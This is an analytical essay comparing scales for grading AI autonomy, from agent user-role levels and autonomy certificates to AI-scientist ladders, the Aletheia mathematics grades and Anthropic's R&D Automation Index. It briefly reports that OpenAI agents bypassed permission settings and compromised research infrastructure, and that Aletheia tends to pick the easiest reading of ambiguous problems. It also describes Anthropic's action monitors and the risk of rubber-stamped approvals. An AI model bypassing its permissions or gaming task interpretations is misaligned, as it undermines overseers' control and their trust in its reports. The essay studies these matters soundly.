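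Autonomy depends partly on capability. A developer can always lower an agent's level by making it ask more questions, but removing the questions doesn't always raise the level in practice. Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent as one that finds a way past every obstacle, which many agents can't do on hard tasks. Morris and colleagues' idea that capability unlocks higher levels of autonomy therefore fits better than treating the two as independent. Capability limits how high a level can usefully go, and the developer chooses a level within that limit.

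Choosing an agent's level of autonomy also takes engineering, because the agent has to be built so that its level can be adjusted. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' levels but finds no systematic account of how to build such an agent in their work or related literature.

### Certifying a level

In the final version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates", which would help others check a developer's claim about an agent, for example that it always consults its user. An outside body, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the non-profit evaluator METR, would issue them. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the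 certificate.

A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment. For example, if the developer gave the agent a tool for changing a database, the certificate would need renewal because the agent might then take actions that require approval.

Certificates could also help developers who combine several agents. If all the agents are at L1, each waits for someone to give it work. Agents that are all at L5 may hardly communicate and be difficult to steer. But the "user" in this framework can be an AI agent. An L1 certificate therefore shows that a user directs the agent closely, and a buyer who wants a person in charge would have to check whether that user is a person.

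Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and is rated L5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it fails, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at L4. If it fails again, the user also gives advice, as at L3, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it first passes.

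This procedure makes an agent's level depend on its capability again. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% with a user to approve its actions. It is at L5 if the pass mark is 65% and at L4 if the pass mark is 80%, even though its design is the same. A failure in the first round is also ambiguous, because the agent may have stopped to wait for permission, as its developer intended, or carried on and done the work badly. A certifying body mainly needs to know whether the agent stops, and it would have to read the logs to find out.

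### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's best-known scale has little to do with the person's role. In July 2024, the company showed employees five stages of progress, which Bloomberg then reported. According to Quartz, executives drew up the stages and could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. The definitions below combine those in Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) with fuller ones from PYMNTS.

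1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents can act on a user's behalf for several days.
4. Innovators can aid in invention.
5. Organisations can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, presents the stages alongside the company's definition of AGI, an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The stages are defined by performance and barely specify how autonomous a system is.

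Only the third level implies anything about supervision, since few users would watch an agent for several days, but the agent might still ask for approval every ten minutes or never. Descriptions of the fourth level differ in a way that matters for research. Axios describes it as AI that can "aid in invention", while PYMNTS describes AI that can develop innovations. A program that suggests molecules for a chemist to consider meets the first description, but the second seems to require a system that does the inventing itself.

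A system also doesn't have to go through the stages in order. AlphaFold has helped scientists make discoveries, which arguably puts it near the fourth stage, but it can't hold a conversation.

Google DeepMind's performance levels do not refer to AI that acts on its own initiative, but Morris and colleagues had already covered autonomy in a second scheme. Axios did not account for that scheme when it wrote at the time that neither OpenAI's five levels nor Google DeepMind's referred to such AI.

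### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has since set two goals for AI that does AI research, both named after jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces them to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman predicted an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, by its own measurements, the company had reached the first goal. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman repeated the claim at a developer conference later that month.

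OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition covers both what the system can do and how it relates to people. But the automated researcher planned for 2028 would also work under human supervision, so the two goals seem to differ mainly in how much the system can do, as OpenAI's five stages do.

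The definition also leaves out questions Feng and colleagues would ask, such as whether the agent waits for approval and whether a researcher can take over halfway. It sets no success rate either. OpenAI reports that over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded. Agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex, so they may well need even more for the multi-day tasks the definition mentions.

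A later instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks agents complete on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. The same "intern" could thus work almost alone on one task and need a collaborator on another. People still need to check the results, because work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take them considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

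How long agents run is an even poorer guide to their role. By August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Yet very little of their output was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue and whether to release a system.

### One literature review at two levels

Suppose two epidemiologists use the same agent to review whether night work raises blood pressure. The model, databases and request are identical. The agent finds 300 studies and plans to drop 60 that are not in English.

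The first epidemiologist has set the agent to send her its plan and list of exclusions, then wait for her comments. She sees that many of the 60 studies followed factory workers in Japan for years, and tells the agent to translate them. The second has turned these check-ins off. His agent drops all 60 studies and finishes the review by lunchtime. It records the exclusions in a log, but he doesn't open it.

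The first agent is at L3 and the second at L5, which are about Levels 4 and 5 on Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale. Both agents have the same grade on the capability grid and on OpenAI's five stages, because they are the same system.

This is useful for oversight. The head of the department can't make the model more reliable, but she can require L3 for any review that informs medical advice and allow L5 for reading lists. She also knows that L3 takes up a specialist's time in the middle of the work. Risk rules can refer to the same levels. Liu and colleagues take their five-level autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues and call for stricter governance at higher levels, so an organisation that follows their advice would have to tighten its controls when someone turns off the system's questions.

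However, the level describes the arrangement on paper. If a user approves every request without reading it, the user is an approver at L4, but the agent in practice works alone. Feng and colleagues warn about this rubber-stamping and don't have a settled solution. They also point out that an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 agent if only one careless approval separates them. Permission settings also offer no protection if the agent can bypass them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they compromised the company's own research infrastructure.

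Grading the system itself is a bigger problem, because the agent in the example has no single level. Its developer could advertise it as L5 by removing the questions, even if its reviews became worse. If agents on the market moved from L3 to L5 within a year, buyers could not tell from the levels whether the agents had improved or had just stopped asking questions. Comparing the two reviews would not answer this either, since the first is better partly because an epidemiologist helped.

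Many evaluators avoid this by testing performance. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy, including one that uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, rely on capability benchmarks. The results of such tests are easier to compare, but they would be the same for the two epidemiologists' agents despite the difference in supervision.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes giving an agent two levels, one for what it is technically able to do and one for how much autonomy its organisation allows it. The capability level sets an upper limit on the allowed level. Advanced coding agents, for example, may be allowed up to A4 and some other coding tools only up to A3, though an organisation can always choose a lower level. The agent that reviewed night work would have one capability level and two allowed levels, one for each epidemiologist.

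## Scales for AI scientists: how much of the research process the system takes over

Researchers who write scales for AI scientists grade systems by which intellectual stages of research they handle. A scale of user roles, such as the one Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed, doesn't measure this. It puts an agent that tidies a bibliography and an agent that proposes a theory of why cells age both at L5 if their users can only watch them or switch them off, although the difference between the two jobs matters to anyone who wants to know how much of science machines can do. In grading the stages, researchers pay particular attention to who chooses the question, which determines what the research is about, and who judges the answer, which determines whether anyone should believe it.

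### From research assistant to scientist

Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) proposed an early scale of this kind in *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*. They objected that existing scales were based only on how people and machines divide the work, without accounting for biomedical discovery. Their own scale rates agents in three areas: hypothesis, experiment and reasoning.

- Level 0, no AI agent: Scientists use machine-learning models as tools and form the hypotheses themselves. In one study, researchers used a version of AlphaFold to predict which proteins interact with a little-understood protein called DONSON, then worked out a hypothesis about what DONSON does.
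- Level 1, research assistant: Scientists set the hypothesis, list the tasks and assign them to the agent.
- Level 2, collaborator: Scientists and the agent refine the hypothesis together, and the agent works out which tasks will test it.
- Level 3, scientist: The agent develops hypotheses that go beyond earlier research and links findings in ways that nobody could infer from the literature alone.

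An agent reaches a level only if it meets that level's standard in all three areas. An agent with Level 3 abilities in experiments but Level 2 in the other two areas is therefore at Level 2. Hung and colleagues likewise grade a materials laboratory by its least automated category.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the levels with genetics. A Level 1 agent writes code to clean a large genetic dataset and find the variants associated with a disease. A Level 2 agent might start from a scientist's hypothesis that a drug helps some people with epilepsy. It would then combine several databases to predict which patients benefit, and test the prediction on cells in a laboratory. A Level 3 agent would help set up new patient groups to study and invent statistical methods for analysing the data.

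The step to Level 3 depends on how original the agent's ideas are as well as on how much it does alone. An agent could work unsupervised for a year and stay at Level 2 if its hypotheses only extended earlier studies directly, so the top of the scale partly measures capability. It is also unclear who chooses the research question at Level 3. In Gao and colleagues' example from cell biology, Level 3 agents identify gaps in knowledge themselves, yet the scientists' role shifts towards "ideation", which presumably includes deciding which gaps to fill.

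In 2024, Gao and colleagues placed ChemCrow, a language model with chemistry tools, at Level 1 and found no agents at Level 2 or 3. These placements are now mainly of historical interest. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Robin, a later system for biology that generates hypotheses, proposes experiments, interprets the data and updates its hypotheses. That is close to the description of Level 2, although Robin can't run the whole cycle of physical experiments by itself.

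Other classifications also use job titles. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 survey by Zheng and colleagues that classifies systems as tools, analysts or scientists, based on the scientific method. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) uses assistant, collaborator, scientist and evaluator. A system in the scientist role attempts larger parts of the research loop with little step-by-step intervention. Evaluation is a separate role, so a system can do research without having the final say on its quality.

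### Four newer ladders

Job titles are open to interpretation because scientists differ in how much they decide. Four more recent surveys describe the division of work in more detail. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, cover the natural sciences, and Ding and colleagues concentrate on computational research. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) examines whole research workflows in many fields. King, who worked on the robots Adam and Eve, reviews the history and future of AI scientists.

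| Level | Wei and colleagues | *AutoResearch AI* | King | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | People do and check everything | AI performs only the calculations and searches people request | AI assists |
| 1 | AI answers a well-defined problem | AI helps with limited tasks such as literature search | AI does one limited task | AI can search and write code, but a person drives |
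| 2 | Agent carries out set stages towards a goal people chose | AI does substantial work, and people verify it | AI joins several tasks, with repeated human selection or approval | AI completes one stage alone |
| 3 | Agent runs the whole discovery cycle with minimal intervention | AI coordinates most of the work, and people handle exceptions | AI runs a closed loop within a fixed question and search space | AI joins several stages, from idea to report |
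| 4 | AI invents instruments, methods and theoretical frameworks | AI completes studies without needing people for routine work | AI forms its own smaller questions within a broad field people chose | Results feed back to determine the next step |
| 5 | Not used | Not used | AI finds important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Open-ended research, an aspiration left off the map of existing systems |

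Wei and colleagues also describe each level mathematically. At Level 1, people choose a type of model and a set of examples, then train the model to minimize its average error on them. The trained model only returns an answer for each new input.

At Level 2, an agent chooses a series of actions:

*a*₀, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ~ π(· | *G*, *T*)

Here π is the agent's policy, which gives the probability that the agent takes each possible action. The vertical bar means "given", *G* is the goal and *T* is the set of tools. The series of actions ends at *a*ₙ, and control then returns to the scientist. An agent could choose thousands of actions and remain at Level 2, because people supply the goal.

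At Level 3, there is no fixed last step. The agent looks for the policy that gives the highest expected value of

*I*₀ + γ*I*₁ + γ²*I*₂ + …

where *I* is how much the agent learns about its hypotheses at each step, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later learning count for less. The agent can also change the hypotheses as it goes.

Suppose a chemist's agent has eight equally likely explanations for why a crystal cracks. A test that rules out half of them provides one bit of information, and a test that identifies the right explanation provides three. The agent could run two quick tests worth one bit each. With γ at 0.9, they are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Or it could spend the first step growing a purer crystal, which teaches it nothing, and then run a decisive test worth three bits. That plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the agent grows the crystal. With γ at 0.4, the quick tests are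 worth 1.4 and the slower plan 1.2, so the agent runs the quick tests.

The Level 3 formula no longer includes the goal *G*, but in Wei and colleagues' description, people still set broad research directions and critically evaluate what the agent finds. They need to because an agent could gain a lot of information about something unimportant, such as the order in which leaves fall on a car park. The formula therefore gives the agent more freedom than the description does. Wei and colleagues nevertheless place existing systems at Level 3, including Robin and Coscientist, an AI agent that researched, designed and carried out a chemical reaction.

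*AutoResearch AI* is much stricter about Level 3. It compares levels by who controls the workflow, who does the work, who has validation authority (the power to decide that a result is correct, new and fit to be accepted) and who is responsible. At Level 2, AI does much of the work, but people decide which lines of research to continue and whether the results are reliable. At Level 3, the system has to make scientifically credible progress through several stages without routine human checks.

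The AI Scientist, which takes an idea through code and experiments to a finished manuscript, is only at L2 on this scale because researchers still have to assess its results. Aider, a tool that edits code, is also at L2. *AutoResearch AI* acknowledges that most of the variation among current systems lies within L2. Its scale therefore does little to help someone choose between them.

The strictness does have an advantage over the scale of user roles. A developer can't raise a system from L2 to L3 just by removing the human checks, because the system must also produce credible work without them. But the level then depends on capability as well as autonomy, so a rater needs to know how good the results are before assigning a level.

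King argues that the field should use one autonomy framework instead of several overlapping ones, and proposes his own. Its upper levels differ mainly in how freely the system can choose its question. The overnight machine is at Level 3 because the chemist fixed both the goal and the search space. A Level 4 system might be told only to study why mixtures glow, and decide for itself which smaller questions to investigate. King therefore gives the search space more weight than most laboratory scales do.

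He also wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability and significance, and he accepts that a Level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work. But his definition of Level 5 requires the ability to identify important problems. A system that chose unimportant problems without human direction would have more autonomy than Level 4 describes, but might not qualify for Level 5.

Ding and colleagues start from five aspects of a system: who takes the initiative, who judges the evidence, whether the system runs experiments without approval at each step, whether it revises hypotheses in response to results, and whether its developers disclose enough for others to check. In practice, a system reaches L4, the highest level that contains any systems, mainly if its results affect the choice of the next step. The AI Scientist can therefore be at L4 on this scale even though people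 give it a topic and a template.

Ding and colleagues divide L4 into mechanical and validated loops. In a mechanical loop, an internal measure, such as a score the system calculates for itself, triggers the next run. In a validated loop, an outside check, such as a physical measurement, leads the system to revise a scientific hypothesis. They classify only CAMEO as validated. This materials platform from 2020 predates AI agents based on language models, and it uses measurements of the material to determine each new experiment. They rate ChatBattery L3 because, although chemists synthesise its final candidate, their results do not guide each round of its search.

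CAMEO also shows that an L4 rating indicates little about supervision. Ding and colleagues record that people could step in at each stage of CAMEO's work. It reached the highest level on their map because of what drives its loop, even though it was less independent of people than some systems at lower levels.

### Three choices behind the top level

The scales differ most at their highest level, on whether a fully autonomous scientist must choose its own question and judge its own answer, and on how many stages of research it must cover.

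| Top level | Choosing the question | Judging the answer | Stages covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Level 4 | System creates frameworks that open up new questions | In the most ambitious version, agents review one another's work | Discovery, plus the invention of instruments and methods |
| *AutoResearch AI*, L4 | System formulates research problems | System validates results, though institutions may audit them later | Whole study |
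| King, Level 5 | System identifies important problems | System needs no human intervention in discovery | Extended research programmes |
| Ding and colleagues, L4 | People may choose the topic | An internal score is enough for a mechanical loop | Enough for results to guide the next step |

Suppose a professor asks an AI system whether language models forget less when they train on smaller batches of data. The system reads the literature, runs 200 experiments, uses each result to choose the next one and writes a paper. Two students then spend a week checking the paper. The system meets Ding and colleagues' requirement for L4. It would not reach King's Level 5, because the professor chose the question, or L3 in *AutoResearch AI*, because the students had to check the work.

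### Who chooses the question

King says that people are still better at finding important questions rather than merely tractable ones. If so, a scale that ignores the choice of question could give its highest level to a system that does everything except the part people do better. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, draws a similar line to King's. An L4 system plans and carries out work within objectives that people set, and an L5 system also identifies the objectives.

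But the requirement is demanding even for people. Many doctoral students spend years on a question their supervisor chose, and their work still counts as research. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, ends its scale with an AI "research associate" in a similar position. The researcher brings an idea or a well-posed question, sets the goals and describes what has already failed. The agent then works for hours or days, recording its experiments and revising its plan, and the researcher evaluates its report.

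There is also a practical case for leaving the research question to people. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) draws lessons from four research attempts that aimed for as much autonomy as possible, but in which people still intervened at key points. It attributes the lack of complete autonomy partly to human preference and partly to limited capability. Google's co-scientist, another of its examples, can't start until a scientist specifies a research goal.

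A system can also have more or less freedom to choose its question. The professor could have asked about batch size, about forgetting in general, or for something useful about language models. Each request would leave the system more to decide than the one before, and only the last comes close to letting it choose its own objective. King's division between a fixed question, a broad field and open-ended research therefore gives more information than a yes-or-no test. A rater still has to decide how broad a field must be, and could reasonably place the request about forgetting in general at either Level 3 or Level 4.

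### Who judges the answer

Validation authority covers separate judgements about whether a result is correct, new and worth publishing. A system may have the means to make one of these judgements but not the others. In the batch-size study, a test on data the model has never seen might show that smaller batches reduce forgetting by 2%. The professor couldn't learn from that test whether somebody had already published the same finding, or whether the comparison was with a badly tuned model.

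*AutoResearch AI* shifts routine validation from people to the system between L2 and L3. For a validated loop, Ding and colleagues require an outside check to determine whether to keep or reject the system's hypothesis. The two requirements are compatible because a person need not perform the outside check. For example, a robot can measure a new alloy's electrical conductivity and show that the software's prediction was wrong, without human involvement. In mathematics, a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, can play a similar role.

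A system that evaluates its own results does not depend on people, but it may be wrong about whether it succeeded and have no way to find out. If the rater counts only human involvement, such a system will appear more autonomous than one that waits for a measurement from an outside laboratory. Ding and colleagues' distinction avoids rewarding self-evaluation, but only for one part of validation. The alloy measurement shows whether a prediction was correct, but not whether anyone needed the result.

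The field also affects how much validation machines can take over. According to *AutoResearch AI*, higher autonomy is likely to be more credible in computing and mathematics, where someone can rerun a program or check a proof with little effort. A claim about a medicine may need years of observation and approval from people who will be accountable for its use. The same AI system might therefore deserve more authority in mathematics than in medicine. A single autonomy level would not show this difference unless the rater also named the field.

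Responsibility does not necessarily pass to a system when it takes over judging results. Even at L4, *AutoResearch AI* allows institutions to oversee systems and audit their work afterwards. An institution could let a system decide that a result is ready to publish and still hold a person responsible for any mistake.

### How many stages the system covers

Counting stages is the simplest way to grade a system, since a rater can usually see whether it wrote a literature review, ran an experiment or produced a manuscript. Ding and colleagues use this test to separate L2, where a system completes one stage, from L3, where it links several. King goes further in defining an AI scientist, saying that a system with any break in its research loop is just a tool.

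The case for covering more stages of research is that the stages depend on one another. A hypothesis generator that never receives experimental results can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. But a system can cover every stage badly. For example, it might make a small change to an existing program, run it, find a tiny improvement and write a paper about it. King himself says that producing a paper automatically is not the same as scientific insight. He thinks such systems have so far made mostly incremental contributions within the code they start from.

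*AutoResearch AI* similarly does not assign L3 based on pipeline length alone. A system that joins ten stages but needs a person to approve each result stays at L2. This seems right for a scale of who controls research, though a count of stages would still help someone who wants to know which jobs the system can do.

*Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to breadth than any of the four newer scales do. Its scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and describes a future "autonomous generalist scientist" that combines AI with robots. Level 1 covers simple help from tools such as ChatGPT. A Level 2 assistant can search the web and run simulations under supervision. A Level 3 partner also does physical experiments, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system works across many disciplines with little or no human guidance.

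The upper levels also correspond to human skill levels. Level 3 matches an undergraduate or master's student, Level 4 approaches a doctoral researcher or professor, and Level 5 surpasses humans. The scale therefore combines several measurements that can vary independently. A program that proves difficult theorems without help would not reach Level 3 because it has no robot arm. A robot that runs thousands of routine tests in one field may need less supervision than a scientist, but it would lack the range of knowledge that Level 4 requires.

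### Grading mathematical results on two axes

Mathematicians have trouble judging claims about AI, because only a handful of people may understand a given problem well enough to say whether its solution matters. This is so even though mathematics needs no physical experiments and mathematicians usually agree on what counts as a proof. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose a scale to make such claims clearer. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, where they built Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics. One part of Aletheia generates a solution, another checks it for errors and a third revises it, until the solution passes the check or the agent reaches a set number of attempts.

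The scale has one axis for autonomy and another for mathematical significance. The autonomy axis uses three letters:

- H, primarily human: People produced the core mathematics, and AI made at most a minor contribution that the authors could have supplied.
- C, collaboration: People and AI both made essential contributions.
- A, essentially autonomous: AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

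Significance runs from 0 to 4. Level 0 is suitable for a student exercise or a mathematics competition. Level 1 is new but falls below the standard of a research paper, while Level 2 is publishable in a reputable journal. Level 3 is a major advance of the kind published in the five leading general journals. Level 4 is a landmark, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues graded their own results. Several concern problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds unsolved. A website now lists them by number.

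| Result | Grade | Contribution of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems 652, 654, 935 and 1040 | A0 | Solved all or part of each problem |
| Erdős problem 1051 | A1 | Solved the problem |
| Eigenweights, a set of constants in arithmetic geometry | A2 | Calculated them after a person posed the questions |
| Generalisation of Erdős problem 1051 | C2 | Solved the original case and suggested a broader one, which people extended and proved |
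| Bounds on independence polynomials | C2 | Proved one inequality and outlined a harder proof, which people completed |
| Complexity bounds for a class of decision problems | H2 | Improved one ingredient of the argument |
| Arithmetic volumes | H2 | Found a proof that the authors preferred to their own |

The letter describes a result rather than Aletheia itself, so one agent can contribute to work at A, C and H. This avoids assigning one level to a system that solves some problems alone and needs a lot of help with others. Significance is rated on a separate axis, so an A alone doesn't imply a breakthrough. In early 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to Level 3, and they warned readers not to treat A2 as evidence that AI had caught up with human mathematicians. Level 2 covers most papers that professional mathematicians write, from the very minor to the highly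 influential.

An A does not mean that the system chose the question or had the final say on the answer. In the eigenweights work, a mathematician asked Aletheia for the constants in one family of cases, then in two more, and it solved each. A person wrote the final paper because the mathematicians involved believed only people can take responsibility for its contents. On King's scale, a system that was given the question would not reach Level 5.

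People did even more of the judging for the Erdős problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave Aletheia 700 problems that the website listed as open, and it returned 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that mathematicians could judge correct or incorrect, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a different reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Human experts rejected most of the solutions that Aletheia's own checker had passed, but the successes that counted as new could still receive an A.

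Those 50 misreadings also bear on whether AI should choose its own questions. Feng, Trinh and colleagues report that when a problem is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the interpretation easiest to answer. A system that sets its own objectives might do the same on a larger scale, although this experiment tested only how Aletheia read questions from people.

The line between H and C depends on what the authors could have done alone, which is hard to know. Aletheia's contribution to the decision-problem paper gave a better bound than any other human or AI attempt, including one by a co-author. The paper still received an H, on the grounds that the AI contributions were a minor part of it and the human authors could have supplied them. A conversation with AI that merely inspires a mathematician's key idea also counts as H, even if the research would not have happened without it. The independence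 polynomials paper received a C, although its authors' use of AI was close to inspiration: they kept some of Aletheia's statements but proved them independently.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose a "Human-AI Interaction Card", which lists the main steps and records whether a person or an AI system took each one. In the card for independence polynomials, a person poses a question, an AI model solves it, the person asks for a harder extension, Aletheia outlines a proof and people work out the details. Readers who disagree with the C rating can use the card to see which step they would weigh differently.

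Problem 935 raises a separate difficulty because people found an earlier solution in the literature after Aletheia solved it. Judging by the logs, Aletheia did not appear to have copied that solution directly, but its developers could not rule out that the model had absorbed the idea during training. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes kinds of autonomous discovery partly by the mathematics a system starts with. A system with access to the whole literature has to go beyond everything known. At the other extreme, a hypothetical "MathZero" would receive only the foundations and have to rediscover the rest. Between the two, researchers could train a model only on mathematics written before a certain date and compare its discoveries with what people found afterwards. If such a model had solved problem 935 without access to the earlier solution, it would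 have rediscovered the result autonomously.

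## Task-by-task ratings: what share of research work AI leads

Feng, Trinh and colleagues grade each mathematical result separately, so Aletheia can be rated autonomous on one Erdős problem and a minor contributor to another paper. Some AI developers and analysts now similarly divide AI research into tasks, rate how far AI has taken over each one, and report what share of the work has reached a given level.

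Task-by-task ratings score each kind of work separately because AI systems do some research jobs much better than others. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeed far more often at monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, than at writing some of the code that runs finished models. Suppose a company's AI system can monitor a training run almost unaided, needs close direction to write code, and is useless for deciding which experiment should get the company's computers. Giving the system the lowest of its three ratings would hide its ability to monitor runs, and giving it the average would describe none of the three jobs.

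A level now rates a task as done at a particular company, including the people who do it. The level may therefore rise because the model improved or because the staff began to trust the model with more of the work.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, wanted better forecasts of when AI will automate AI research and development (R&D). Forecasters usually extend a trend in something easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of the tasks that AI can finish. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI argues that such trends can miss the hardest parts of the job. For example, it is easy to test whether an AI system can adapt a small language model, but harder to test whether it can do other work a researcher may face, such as coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

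Economists who study automation in other jobs often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 US occupations into tasks. The occupation closest to AI researcher has 15 tasks. The first, to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, could describe nearly everything an AI researcher does.

Epoch AI wrote its own list of over sixty tasks, in six categories that correspond to parts of the research cycle. One category, "Run", covers work such as carrying out training runs and making finished systems available to the public. Its three subcategories, each containing several tasks, are monitoring runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the service stable for users. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts could plausibly be automated at very different times. It divided tasks more finely where they require "taste", such as deciding whether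 to try a promising training method on a larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can do this.

Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Rating | What AI does | Example: monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Not used | Adds nothing | An engineer watches the graphs herself |
| 1, Marginal | Is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, without changing how the work is done or who does it | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
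| 2, Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task meaningfully, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI highlights odd measurements, and she checks each one |
| 3, Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | AI investigates a fault she points out, and she decides how to fix it |
| 4, Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output | She asks AI to keep the run healthy, and approves its plan to restart from Friday's copy |
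| 5, Autonomous | Does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | AI finds the fault and restarts the run, and she learns of it on Monday |

Epoch AI calls this a scale of automation, but the upper ratings depend on who makes the decisions, which is a matter of autonomy. The lower ratings depend more on whether AI is useful. A task reaches 2 only if AI speeds it up or improves it. The descriptions of 3, 4 and 5 don't mention speed, so a task could go from 2 to 4 without getting faster.

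Epoch AI warns that its ratings are quite subjective, and suggests that others could find better ways to assign them, such as tests inside AI companies. It also warns that the list of tasks may go out of date. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise what they have learned, but AI systems might communicate in some other way and never need them. Future systems might even make progress by routes that barely resemble human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss most of what they did.

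The share of tasks that AI leads can change when the list of tasks changes, even if AI gets no better at any of them. Suppose a company rates 60 tasks and AI leads 15, or 25%. If ten of the tasks AI doesn't lead become unnecessary, its share rises to 15 out of 50, or 30%. But automation can also create work for people, such as reading reports from hundreds of agents. If it instead added ten such tasks to the original 60, AI's share would fall to 15 out of 70, or 21%. A company that wants to show a trend must either keep the old list, which gradually stops describing its work, or update it and lose the ability to compare new results with old ones.

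### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Three months after Epoch AI published its list, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied the same rating scale to its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the result as one of three measurements for the public. The other two cover how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power.

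The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic considers a prototype, rates research tasks from Automation Level 0 (AL0) to AL5. The evidence comes from internal work records, including Slack messages and other documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, then reported how much of the work had reached each of the upper levels.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. That 90% includes the 26% Claude led, so more than 64% of the work was at AL3 itself and less than 10% was below it.

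"Leads" is easy to misunderstand because, in ordinary English, someone who leads or drives research decides where it should go. Ghaffary uses similar language in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describing more than a quarter of the work as "driven by" Claude. On Epoch AI's scale, a system can lead a task even when a person chooses the question, writes a short request, corrects the system halfway and approves the result.

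The top level may also have changed between the two schemes. Epoch AI's 5 requires AI to do a task from end to end. Mint describes AL5 as requiring the system to identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. An AI system that someone had permanently assigned to a training run could reach Epoch AI's 5 for that task, but whether it reached AL5 would depend on whether noticing a fault counts as identifying a problem. The absence of any AL5 work is therefore less informative than it looks, because it partly depends on how much the rater expects a single task to include.

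Each step in building the index could also affect the result. Written records cover some work better than others. An agent that fixes a program leaves a long trail of messages and code, while a researcher who drops a bad idea over lunch may leave nothing. A rater who relied on the records would see the agent's contribution more clearly than the researcher's. But people also tend to complain in writing when an agent fails, and may not mention the tasks it completes without trouble.

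Using Claude to rate Claude's work is also risky, because the model might accept an engineer's claim that "Claude did the whole thing" and miss the hour she spent correcting it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this danger and the lack of a standard method. A simple check would be to give several people the same records and see how often they agreed with the model and with one another. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor measurements such as these, and they could run this check.

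The index also doesn't measure how closely people supervise work at AL4. According to Raj, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reached a person. These monitors look for unsafe behaviour, so the figures don't measure how carefully researchers check an agent's science. But with so many agents, some approvals could easily become the rubber-stamping that Feng, McDonald and Zhang warn about, which would put work rated AL4 close to AL5 in practice.

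### A threshold or an average

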